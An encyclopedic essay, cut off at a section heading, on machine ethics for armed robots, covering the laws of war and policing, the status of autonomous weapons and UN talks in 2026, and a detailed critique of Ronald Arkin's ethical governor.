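# How robots could tell justified from unjustified force: machine ethics, its mechanisms and what the public expects of them

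## What a robot must decide before it uses force

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own behaviour meets moral standards. Its hardest application is the armed robot that must decide within seconds whether force against a person is justified. Suppose such a robot guards the gate of an army supply depot in a town near the front, where about sixty local people queue each morning for work. A man leaves the queue forty metres from the gate and runs towards it with something dark in his right hand. At five metres a second, he will reach it in eight seconds.

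Before deciding whether to shoot him, the robot must judge whether he is an enemy soldier out of uniform, a labourer or a thief. It must also judge whether he threatens anybody, which depends on whether the object is a grenade or a telephone and on what he means to do with it. Then it must consider whether a shouted warning or a closed gate would stop him, how much force to use if neither would, and whom in the queue behind him a bullet would hit if it missed him or went through him. It has eight seconds to do all this. The longer it watches the object, the better it can judge the threat, but the fewer alternatives to shooting it has left, because a gate that takes four seconds to close is useless once he is within twenty metres.

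### Four kinds of ethical machine

Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. Machine ethics differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people use computers. Researchers first met to discuss building ethical machines at a symposium in 2005. In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for university work on machine ethics in autonomous robots.

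The philosopher James Moor classified machines by how much ethics is involved in the way they work. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use does people good or harm, whether or not its designers intended it. In July 2016, for example, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. The police made every decision, but the robot gave them a way to carry it out that they would not otherwise have had. An *implicit ethical agent* is built to be safe but does no moral reasoning. An example would be a sentry gun with a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from swinging towards its own barracks.

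An *explicit ethical agent* holds moral categories in a form it can compute with. The robot at the gate would qualify if its software contained a rule against shooting people who surrender, a way to recognise surrender, and a step that applies the rule before the gun fires. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has the consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts about things in the world) that we ordinarily attribute to adult humans. No armed robot is a full ethical agent, and the only available example is the human sentry whom the robot replaces.

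A machine can belong to several of these kinds at once. For example, a gun with a mechanical stop may well also run a surrender check. Work on justified force focuses mostly on explicit agents. Some philosophers object that only full agents make moral judgments, however well other agents behave.

### Rules first or learning first

In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished two ways to design a machine that makes moral decisions. In top-down design, the engineer turns a stated moral theory or code into procedures. It may be a list of commands, like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, or a formula for adding up good and bad consequences. In bottom-up design, the machine responds to a great many cases without being given a theory. People or a scoring procedure rate its responses as better or worse, and its internal settings change until the responses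 agree with the ratings.

At the gate, the two designs fail in different ways. A top-down robot may have a good rule that it can fire on someone who is about to kill. But the rule doesn't describe what "about to kill" looks like through a camera at forty metres, so the robot can't reliably tell whether the man meets that standard. A bottom-up robot trained on thousands of filmed approaches may be rather good at telling, but nobody can determine by inspecting it which standard it has learned, or be confident about how it will judge a scene unlike those it trained on. Wallach and Allen expected that a workable machine would need both approaches, and engineers now call such a combination of written rules and learned components a hybrid system.

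### The standards of war

Whichever approach the engineer takes, someone has to supply the standards. For force in war, international humanitarian law already contains standards written for people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems from a UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), records provisional agreement that this law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The commander who posts the robot at the gate, rather than the robot itself, can therefore break the law, and a mechanism inside the robot is one way the commander complies with it.

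The fullest statement of the rules is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but its core rules bind them as customary law. The rule of distinction lets armed forces direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a robot has to classify what people are doing as well as what they are wearing. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it does not justify breaking the other rules.

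Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. The protocol gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the weapon and the moment that will spare civilians most, to warn them where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be the wrong one. Because of that last duty, a robot must keep checking after it has decided to fire.

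Nobody may attack a combatant who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This protection covers a combatant who is in the enemy's power, clearly shows that he means to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, provided that he does not attempt a hostile act or an escape. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, for example by raising his hands to surrender.

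As well as the law, a force must follow its rules of engagement, which are orders setting out when, where and against whom it may or must use force on a given mission. These are often stricter than the law. The depot's commander could forbid all fire towards the queue, even if an attack would satisfy every rule above.

### Double effect and double intention

Proportionality concedes that an attacker may go ahead in the knowledge that civilians will die. The usual moral defence of this is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. On this doctrine a person may do something that he knows will have a bad effect if four conditions hold:

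- the act is permissible in itself;
- he intends only the good effect;
- the bad effect is not his means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Suppose the runner does have a grenade, and the robot shoots him, but the bullet goes on to kill a woman in the queue. If the grenade would have killed several people, the shot may pass all four conditions. Suppose instead that the robot fires into the queue so that the crowd stampedes across the man's path and stops him. Even if one person dies in each case, the second act fails the conditions because the plan works by harming the crowd. A robot that only counted deaths would treat the two acts the same. A programmer could catch the difference by having the robot test whether its plan would still succeed if the bystanders came to no harm, which is true of the shot but not of the stampede. Passing this test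 does not settle whether the robot has a good intention.

Michael Walzer thought the doctrine too easy on soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he pointed out that an officer can meet the condition about intention merely by not wanting the civilians dead, without taking any risk to protect them. Walzer asked for a double intention: the soldier must aim at the military target and also try to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians, even at some risk to himself. His example came from the First World War memoir of Frank Richards, a British private who cleared cellars in a French village with grenades. It was safer to throw first and look afterwards, but Richards and his comrades shouted down the steps before throwing, which gave any German below time to shoot at them. On one occasion a young woman came up.

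This demand is much heavier for a soldier than for a robot, because losing a robot costs only money. The robot at the gate could let the man come close enough to see his hand clearly, and accept being destroyed if he is holding a grenade. That reasoning fails when other people are within range of the grenade, as they would be at most gates, but it still explains why Walzer's version has appealed to engineers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that version into the design of his ethical governor, a software component that examines each proposed use of force and blocks any that doesn't meet written constraints.

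### Policing, and the same act under two laws

If the gate were in a city at peace and the robot belonged to the police, different standards would apply. The best-known international statement of them is the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). The principles allow an officer to fire at a person in self-defence or in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or for a few related purposes, such as arresting someone who poses a grave danger to life and resists. Even then, the officer may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient, and may shoot with intent to kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

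Imminence means that the threat is about to be carried out, so a suspicion about what the man may do tomorrow is not enough. Necessity means that nothing milder would stop him. Last resort adds that the officer has tried milder means or has good reason to think they would fail. The law of private self-defence has a broadly similar structure in most countries, but a robot has no life of its own to defend, so its use of force could be justified only as the defence of other people.

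Proportionality means something different in police law than in the law of war. Police law compares the force used with the threat the person poses, while the law of war compares the harm to civilians with the military advantage and does not count the deaths of enemy soldiers. An engineer who wrote one proportionality module for both settings would get at least one of them wrong.

| Act | In armed conflict | In policing |
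|---|---|---|
| Shooting an armed opponent in his sleep | Lawful on the usual reading, because an enemy soldier is a target by status | Unlawful: he threatens nobody at that moment, and officers can arrest him |
| Shooting an armed man as he runs away | Lawful: retreat is not surrender | Unlawful, unless his escape would put lives in grave danger |
| Firing at a gunman in the knowledge that a bystander will probably die | Lawful if the expected civilian harm is not excessive for the military advantage | Very hard to justify, and only to save life |
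| Driving armed men out of a building with tear gas | Unlawful: the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare | Lawful if necessary and proportionate |

The law of war is stricter than the rules for police in at least one respect, because it bans tear gas as a method of warfare while police may use it. The line between the two sets of rules is also not always clear, since some lawyers hold that even in war soldiers should capture a sleeping enemy rather than kill him if they can do so without risk.

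A robot therefore cannot judge the man at the gate until someone has established which body of law governs him, and his presence in a war zone is not enough to decide that. If he is an enemy fighter on the attack, the law of war applies. If he is a thief, or a labourer in a rage about his wages, the soldiers at the depot are doing police work and the stricter test applies. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (1 December 2025), the UN General Assembly affirmed that autonomous weapons are subject to both humanitarian law and human rights law, from which the policing standards derive.

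### What fielded weapons did in late 2026

Published accounts of autonomous weapons in service describe a far simpler process than this. The Turkish outlet Anews explained that once a person has activated such a weapon, it starts an attack when its sensor data match target characteristics that people defined beforehand, and that the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A match partly establishes who or what is there, but not whether force is necessary or whether a warning would have been enough.

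Sources disagree about whether "fully autonomous" weapons are in use, largely because they define the term differently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses a narrow definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it both selects and engages its targets once someone has switched it on. Sentry guns meet this definition, as do Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. A person may be able to interrupt these systems, but too slowly to make much difference. By this definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, though Phalanx and Iron Dome mostly fire at objects rather than people. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and on that basis calls them "already a reality".

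According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch reported that by August 2026 no weapon in routine operational use carried out every step from radar detection to strike by itself. Semi-autonomous drones, however, had become common. An operator chooses the area or the general target, and AI takes over the final guidance, which keeps the drone on course when the enemy jams its radio link. Semafor stated that fully autonomous weapons are in use, and cited reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. It did not define "fully autonomous", so those drones may be the same semi-autonomous kind. In an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have seen some use in conflict zones but no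 widespread rollout.

Most of the disagreement is about what the operator of such a drone has chosen. The GGE on LAWS characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the parameters of the target. A drone meets this definition if its operator chooses only a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, but not if he chooses the particular vehicle, though the hardware may be identical. Outsiders often cannot tell which choice the operator made because, as Anews noted, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

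Human review can also be very brief. According to Vesti.bg, *+972 Magazine* and the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender marked thousands of people in Gaza as linked to Hamas, and that early in the campaign a person may have spent as little as twenty seconds checking a target. Israeli officials dispute this account and describe Lavender as a tool that assists analysts. If the reports are right, a person approved each strike but had little more time to decide than the robot at the gate.

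### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a result. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the text's characterisation of autonomous weapons and its affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it complained that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened the text. It said the final version left out ethical considerations, predictability and explainability, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. If that is right, the text does not cover the standards of policing.

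In an earlier draft, from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS would have required states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. A bottom-up robot that kept learning in the field whom it may shoot would probably not meet that requirement.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate argued that existing law fully applies, that there is no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that each state should decide the form of human control for itself.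 In November some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or "elaborate", according to the Los Angeles Times.

The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. States that want a treaty sooner can go through the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Vesti.bg reported that 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations when the Assembly's First Committee voted in October 2026. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was among the nine that abstained.

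## Arkin's ethical governor and rule-based control of force

While states negotiate rules for people who use autonomous weapons, some engineers have tried to program the existing rules into the weapons. The best-known attempt is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the work to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He spent one year surveying opinion about such robots, one on design, and one building and testing a prototype. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

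### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be perfect. One reason is that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view when a soldier in fear for his life might shoot.

A robot also lacks the fear, anger and desire for revenge that drive some soldiers to kill civilians and prisoners. Arkin added that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and he thought a machine need not have it. He expected robots to have better sensors eventually, and to combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also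 report their crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relied on a survey that a US Army medical team carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. In anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. Over a third thought that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. On other questions the team reported the two services separately:

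| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

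Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. That fits Arkin's explanation. But the mistreatment consisted of unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property, and software that controls a gun would not have prevented the hitting or kicking.

Most of the other figures record attitudes. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who said they had mistreated someone. Harben (2007) explained in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the team had studied ethics to improve training, and better training is an alternative to robots as a remedy for misconduct. The survey also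 contains no rate of misconduct for robots to compare with the rate for troops, and Arkin needs both.

Arkin also cites a finding that weakens his own argument. In interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed this figure. If it is even partly right, though, emotion holds soldiers back from killing as well as driving them to it, and a robot without emotions would lack that restraint and have to rely entirely on its rules.

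### From a proposed attack to permission

Arkin named the governor after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within a safe range of speed. The governor is a separate component between the robot's control software and its weapons. In the notation of *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012), the control software proposes an action ρ. If ρ is lethal, the governor lets it through only if it belongs to P<sub>l-ethical</sub>, the set of lethal actions that satisfy every constraint. Otherwise the governor replaces ρ with ø, which means doing nothing, or with an acceptable alternative.

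The governor runs only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and while there is a military need for it. The design also assumes that the robot can tell fighters from civilians with a known degree of certainty, which its designers admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Given all that, the prototype of 2009 worked as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack on a target.
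2. An evidence generator turns data from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It redoes this each time the control software submits an action.
3. The governor fetches the active constraints. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and changing them takes the permission of two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the mission.
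4. An interpreter tests the prohibitions against the assertions. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack. If it does so because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.
5. The interpreter tests the obligations. Unless at least one applies, the governor blocks the attack.
6. A collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without doing too much harm to civilians. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.
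7. If the attack has passed every test, the governor releases the weapon. If not, the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor informs the robot's planning software, and through it the human commander, which constraint stood in the way.

The robot may therefore use force only when it is obliged to and no rule prohibits it. The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers at almost any time, and a human soldier often decides whether to use that permission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan did not want a robot to have this choice. "Permissibility alone is inadequate," they wrote in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. If the robot can attack only what a written order tells it to attack, it is easier to trace the attack to a person.

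Suppose that the man running at the depot gate does have a grenade. Shooting him may break no prohibition, but if the commander's only standing order is to engage enemy vehicles, the robot will hold its fire while the grenade goes off. To defend the people in the queue, it needs an obligation such as "stop anyone who attacks the people at the gate with a weapon". A gap in the orders leads to inaction rather than a wrongful shooting. The robot also cannot choose to show mercy. If an obligation applies, no prohibition forbids the attack, and the harm to civilians is within the limit, it attacks, even where a soldier might have let a frightened conscript run away.

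### How much civilian harm the governor tolerates

To apply proportionality, the governor compares the civilian harm it expects with the military necessity of the target, meaning how much destroying it matters to the mission. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human being assigns the necessity. In the prototype it ran from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the governor looked up the answer in a table:

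| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The developers called these values purely hypothetical. Oddly, levels 3 and 4 have identical effects, and level 5 permits every category of harm. The First Additional Protocol requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Here, people do most of that weighing before the robot takes off, when they choose the number for the target and decide where "low" harm ends and "medium" begins. The governor applies these choices consistently but can't assess whether they are reasonable.

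The search for a weapon starts with the most effective one and tries every release position from which it would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest expected "carnage", a total that covers casualties and damage to buildings. If that total is too high for the target's necessity, the search moves on to a less effective weapon.

This procedure stops at the first weapon that passes, so it does not necessarily find the least harmful attack. If a large bomb would kill two civilians and the table allows that, the procedure selects it without checking a missile that might have killed nobody. The developers meant this step to implement Walzer's double intention, which requires soldiers to reduce harm to civilians, not just keep it within a limit. To implement it, the estimator would have to compare all the weapons before choosing.

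### The funeral and the convoy

The developers tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. An unmanned aircraft flew a fixed route and was authorized to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. They set the aircraft's control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. This was loosely based on an incident reported in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The evidence generator produced assertions that the target was a group of soldiers, that the aircraft had identified it, that it was inside the kill zone and that it was near a cultural landmark. The governor blocked the attack because one of its prohibitions covered targets near cultural landmarks,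 which included cemeteries.

The prohibition depended on where the men were, not on the fact that they were mourning. It would not have applied if they had buried their comrade in an open field, and it would have protected them even if they had gone to the cemetery to set up a mortar. The governor reached the answer that many people would want, but its reason fails when the location is a poor guide to what people are doing there.

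The prohibition was also broader than the law behind it. Its written description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on any identified target *near* cultural property. The law protects the site but not the fighters beside it, and the site can lose that protection if a force uses it for military purposes. In translating the rule, the programmer made the robot more cautious, but a mistake in translation could as easily make it less cautious.

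In another scenario, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition barred attacking the convoy itself, and one obligation applied: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The estimator began with a 500-pound guided bomb. It rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital, because a prohibition protected hospitals, and positions that would have damaged the apartment building, because the harm would have been too great for a target of this importance. It then found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permitted the attack.

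Whether the system may kill the people in the taxi depends on the level of military necessity that somebody assigned to the convoy. In their account of the tests, the developers describe the necessity of targets in the area as relatively low, at level 2, but they call the necessity of this attack moderate. If the deaths in the taxi count as low harm, the table permits the attack on either description, though it would forbid it at level 1. Level 3 would also permit medium harm, so the discrepancy could have mattered if the taxi had been a bus with more people in it.

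The search also missed some options in the convoy case. The developers had given the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile only 20%, but they had also given the missile a tiny fraction of the bomb's blast radius, and the aircraft carried four. If each missile had an independent 20% chance, firing all four would have had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy, perhaps with no danger to the taxi. The search never tested this option because the bomb had already passed. It also never tested waiting, because it varied the weapon, the aim and the release position but not the time. If the convoy had driven on, it would have left a parked taxi behind. The legal definition of precaution includes choosing the moment that will spare civilians most.

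### Building restraint in earlier

The governor was one of four parts of Arkin's design. Another, ethical behavioural control, would build constraints into each of the robot's behaviours so that the control software would not propose unlawful attacks to begin with. Briggs's lecture slides, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2010), compare this to shovelling less coal into a steam engine instead of relying on the governor to slow it down. Formally, no behaviour's response to any situation may belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. The slides quote Arkin's 2009 book as calling these "initial thoughts" that needed more research before general use. The simulated aircraft had no such restraint and proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

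### A variable called guilt

Another part, the ethical adaptor, keeps a number called guilt and restricts the robot's weapons after an attack has gone wrong. Arkin and colleagues stated that the robot feels nothing and that the number only changes what it does. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explained that he chose guilt because it can lead people to change constructively after they have harmed others.

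After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it did from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If this exceeds its forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates

Guilt = a × (β − θ),

where β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission, and a is a scaling factor. To get β, the adaptor adds up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight, and a term that depends on operator input. The prototype used these weights:

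| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's necessity allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed | 25 |

In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor counts each of the two forecasts as wrong by one step. The multiplier *a* is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, and nothing is added or subtracted for the operator or the threshold. The result is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100 for the mission.

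Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. At a guilt level of 57.75, the helicopter can no longer use its bombs, but it can still use its Hellfire missiles and chain gun. It attacks a second target with a missile and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches 100 and the adaptor switches off every weapon. The helicopter may go on scouting, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator has overridden the adaptor. Guilt also rises if the robot's operators criticise its conduct, and during a mission only an override can lower it.

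The designers said they chose the weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, but the structure of the formula matters too. The calculation starts only when harm exceeds the forecast, so a robot that correctly predicts twenty civilian deaths accrues no guilt from its own assessment. The adaptor mainly measures bad forecasting, which is a good reason to disarm a robot but only part of what people mean by guilt. The scaling factor also falls to 0.5 on missions of high importance, so the same unexpected harm adds half as much guilt as it would on a minor mission. The adaptor is therefore slowest to disarm the robot on the missions where commanders already tolerate the most harm.

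### Signatures and overrides

The remaining part, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people in charge. Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

1. He logs in, and the system checks his authority and the date of his training.
2. He chooses a mission that a superior has approved.
3. He reads and accepts each obligation to use force in turn, along with news reports of relevant cases.
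4. He reads and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to take responsibility.

The advisor also manages overrides during the mission. An operator can immediately stop an attack that the governor permits, but if the governor forbids an attack, the robot can fire only if two people authorise it after reading an explanation of each rule they would break. The system then sends a report to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues took the idea of allowing the robot to fire when the governor forbids it from Walzer, who accepted that leaders might have to break the laws of war if catastrophe was imminent. But they were uneasy about this override and suggested that it might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system could err only by not firing.

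They defined the final permission as an "exclusive or", meaning the weapon may fire if the governor permits it or the operator activates an override, but not both. Taken literally, this is dangerous. If an operator uses the override to stop an attack and the governor then withdraws permission because a civilian has appeared, the override reverses that refusal and the weapon is free to fire. The version that Arkin described to Communications of the ACM avoids this with two separate controls, one of which works like a big red button that only ever means "don't shoot".

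The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues replied that they could solve this problem by making people explicitly accept responsibility at every step. A signature establishes who chose to send the robot and on what orders, but it is weaker evidence that this person could have foreseen a mistake by the robot's sensors, and blaming them for such a mistake seems unfair.

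In their modest test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user preparing two missions, one based on the Taliban funeral and one on a video of an American Apache helicopter whose pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases. They left it to later experiments to test whether people who read such rules obey them more often.

### What a filter can't do

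*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that the governor only constrains attacks generated by other software and doesn't generate lawful actions itself. At the depot gate, an obligation to protect the queue has no effect if the control software doesn't propose stopping the man with the grenade, because the governor checks its obligations only when it has an attack to examine. If the software proposes shooting him when closing the gate would have been enough, the governor can block or adjust the shot, but it doesn't look for a less forceful alternative.

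Arkin's team intended the governor as a bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot kills. Besides permitting or forbidding an attack, it can choose the weapon and position, and it can request a new plan from the planning software. These features make it a reasonable safety device, but they don't generate good proposals for action. Those were supposed to come from ethical behavioural control, a part of the design that Arkin had only sketched.

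*Humanitarian Algorithms* also criticises the governor for not learning and so depending on people to adjust it. Arkin left learning out on purpose. He told Weng that a robot learning in the field might start to generalise about whom it could attack, but that learning after a mission was acceptable.

Another weakness is that the estimator reduces harm to a total. It rates two attacks with the same expected toll as equal, even if one would kill a town's only surgeon or hit a town that has already lost fifty people that week. The designers respond that the governor applies prohibitions before it compares casualties. For example, it rules out any position from which an attack would damage a hospital, however important the target. This protects only what the programmers thought to list, and the estimator counts everyone else as part of the total.

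The governor also doesn't add up predicted harm across attacks. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes a running measure of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from acceptable conduct. Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total, so the criticism does not apply to his whole design, but it does apply to how the governor handles predicted harm. If a robot made ten attacks that each killed the passengers of one taxi, the governor would count each attack as low harm and would not register the total.

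Matthias (2011) argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* that the comparison with the steam engine is misleading. The owner of an engine wants the governor to work, since without it the engine may destroy itself. But the owner of a military robot may sometimes want it to fire when the governor blocks it. Matthias concludes that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. The two-person override and the report to lawyers partly address this by making it harder for one angry operator to make the robot fire. They don't help if the army that owns the robot writes lax constraints or sets every target's necessity at 5.

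The demonstrations were simulations with invented weapon data, in which the aircraft always identified its targets correctly. They show that the logic runs as designed, but not that it would reduce civilian deaths. Arkin accepted this, and told Weng that the system was a proof of concept and "not intended to be fielded".

He also said that nobody could yet capture all the laws of war in software. He would give such robots only narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in high-intensity wars between states, and he excluded modern counterinsurgency. This weakens the survey's support for his argument, because the survey came from a counterinsurgency in Iraq. He also cited atrocities in the two world wars, which were wars between states, but gave no figures for how common they were.

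### What became of the design

The project ended around 2010. Arkin told *Communications of the ACM* that researchers hand in such work and get "little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Defense Department planned to use it. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* accepts his main point, that human soldiers are unreliable and commit war crimes alarmingly often, but calls some of his architecture "already dated".

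Arkin also moved the governor into health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face so that a carer no longer sees what the patient feels, which harms their relationship. Arkin's group designed a robot to watch them both and step in with words or gestures when, for example, one starts shouting or walking out. Its rules came from guides to occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. Unlike the military version, this "intervening" governor starts actions of its own. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that the robot was able to put the patient's safety ahead of its other obligations. In 2017 Arkin's group was testing it with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes his work on how robots could reconcile ethical theories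 that recommend different actions.

Other researchers also used a separate component to check a robot's actions before it takes them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) added mathematical proof that a robot's decision software never carries out a plan it has classified as unethical when an ethical one is available. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model that an enforcer runs alongside the robot's ordinary software. People can change the rules without rebuilding the robot, much as Arkin's operators could load new rules of engagement for each mission.

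In December 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV to find ways to assess whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. The programme produces benchmarks and, according to *Wanted* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, does not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes the closest recent design to Arkin's. It would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into machine-readable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some classes of attack, the system would need a separate "allow" from the legal controls of each of several designated officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise force alone. The paper leaves the design's application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

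## Telling who may be attacked, and acting under doubt

A robot can apply a rule against attacking civilians only after some part of it has labelled a person a civilian. Every mechanism for ethical control has this weakness, whether it applies written rules, simulates consequences or has learned from examples, because each one starts from a description of the scene. If a man runs at a depot gate holding a telephone and the camera software reports a grenade, the robot may kill him even if its reasoning is flawless.

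Arkin's governor handles doubt by comparing two numbers. The perception software attaches a certainty value, λ, to each label. For example, it might label a figure "combatant, 0.93". Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each kind of label. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can change its position or tactics to get a better look. Arkin and colleagues also planned to update λ using reports from the wider military network, but they had not yet chosen a method.

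Once λ passes the threshold, the prototype records only that it has identified the target. If the threshold is 0.90, every later step treats a man with a λ of 0.91 the same as a man with a λ of 0.999. The estimate of civilian harm covers the people around the target, but not the 9% chance that the first man is himself a civilian. The device can be no more reliable than the discrimination it depends on, which the designers assumed engineers would eventually achieve.

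### What a camera detects and whom the law protects

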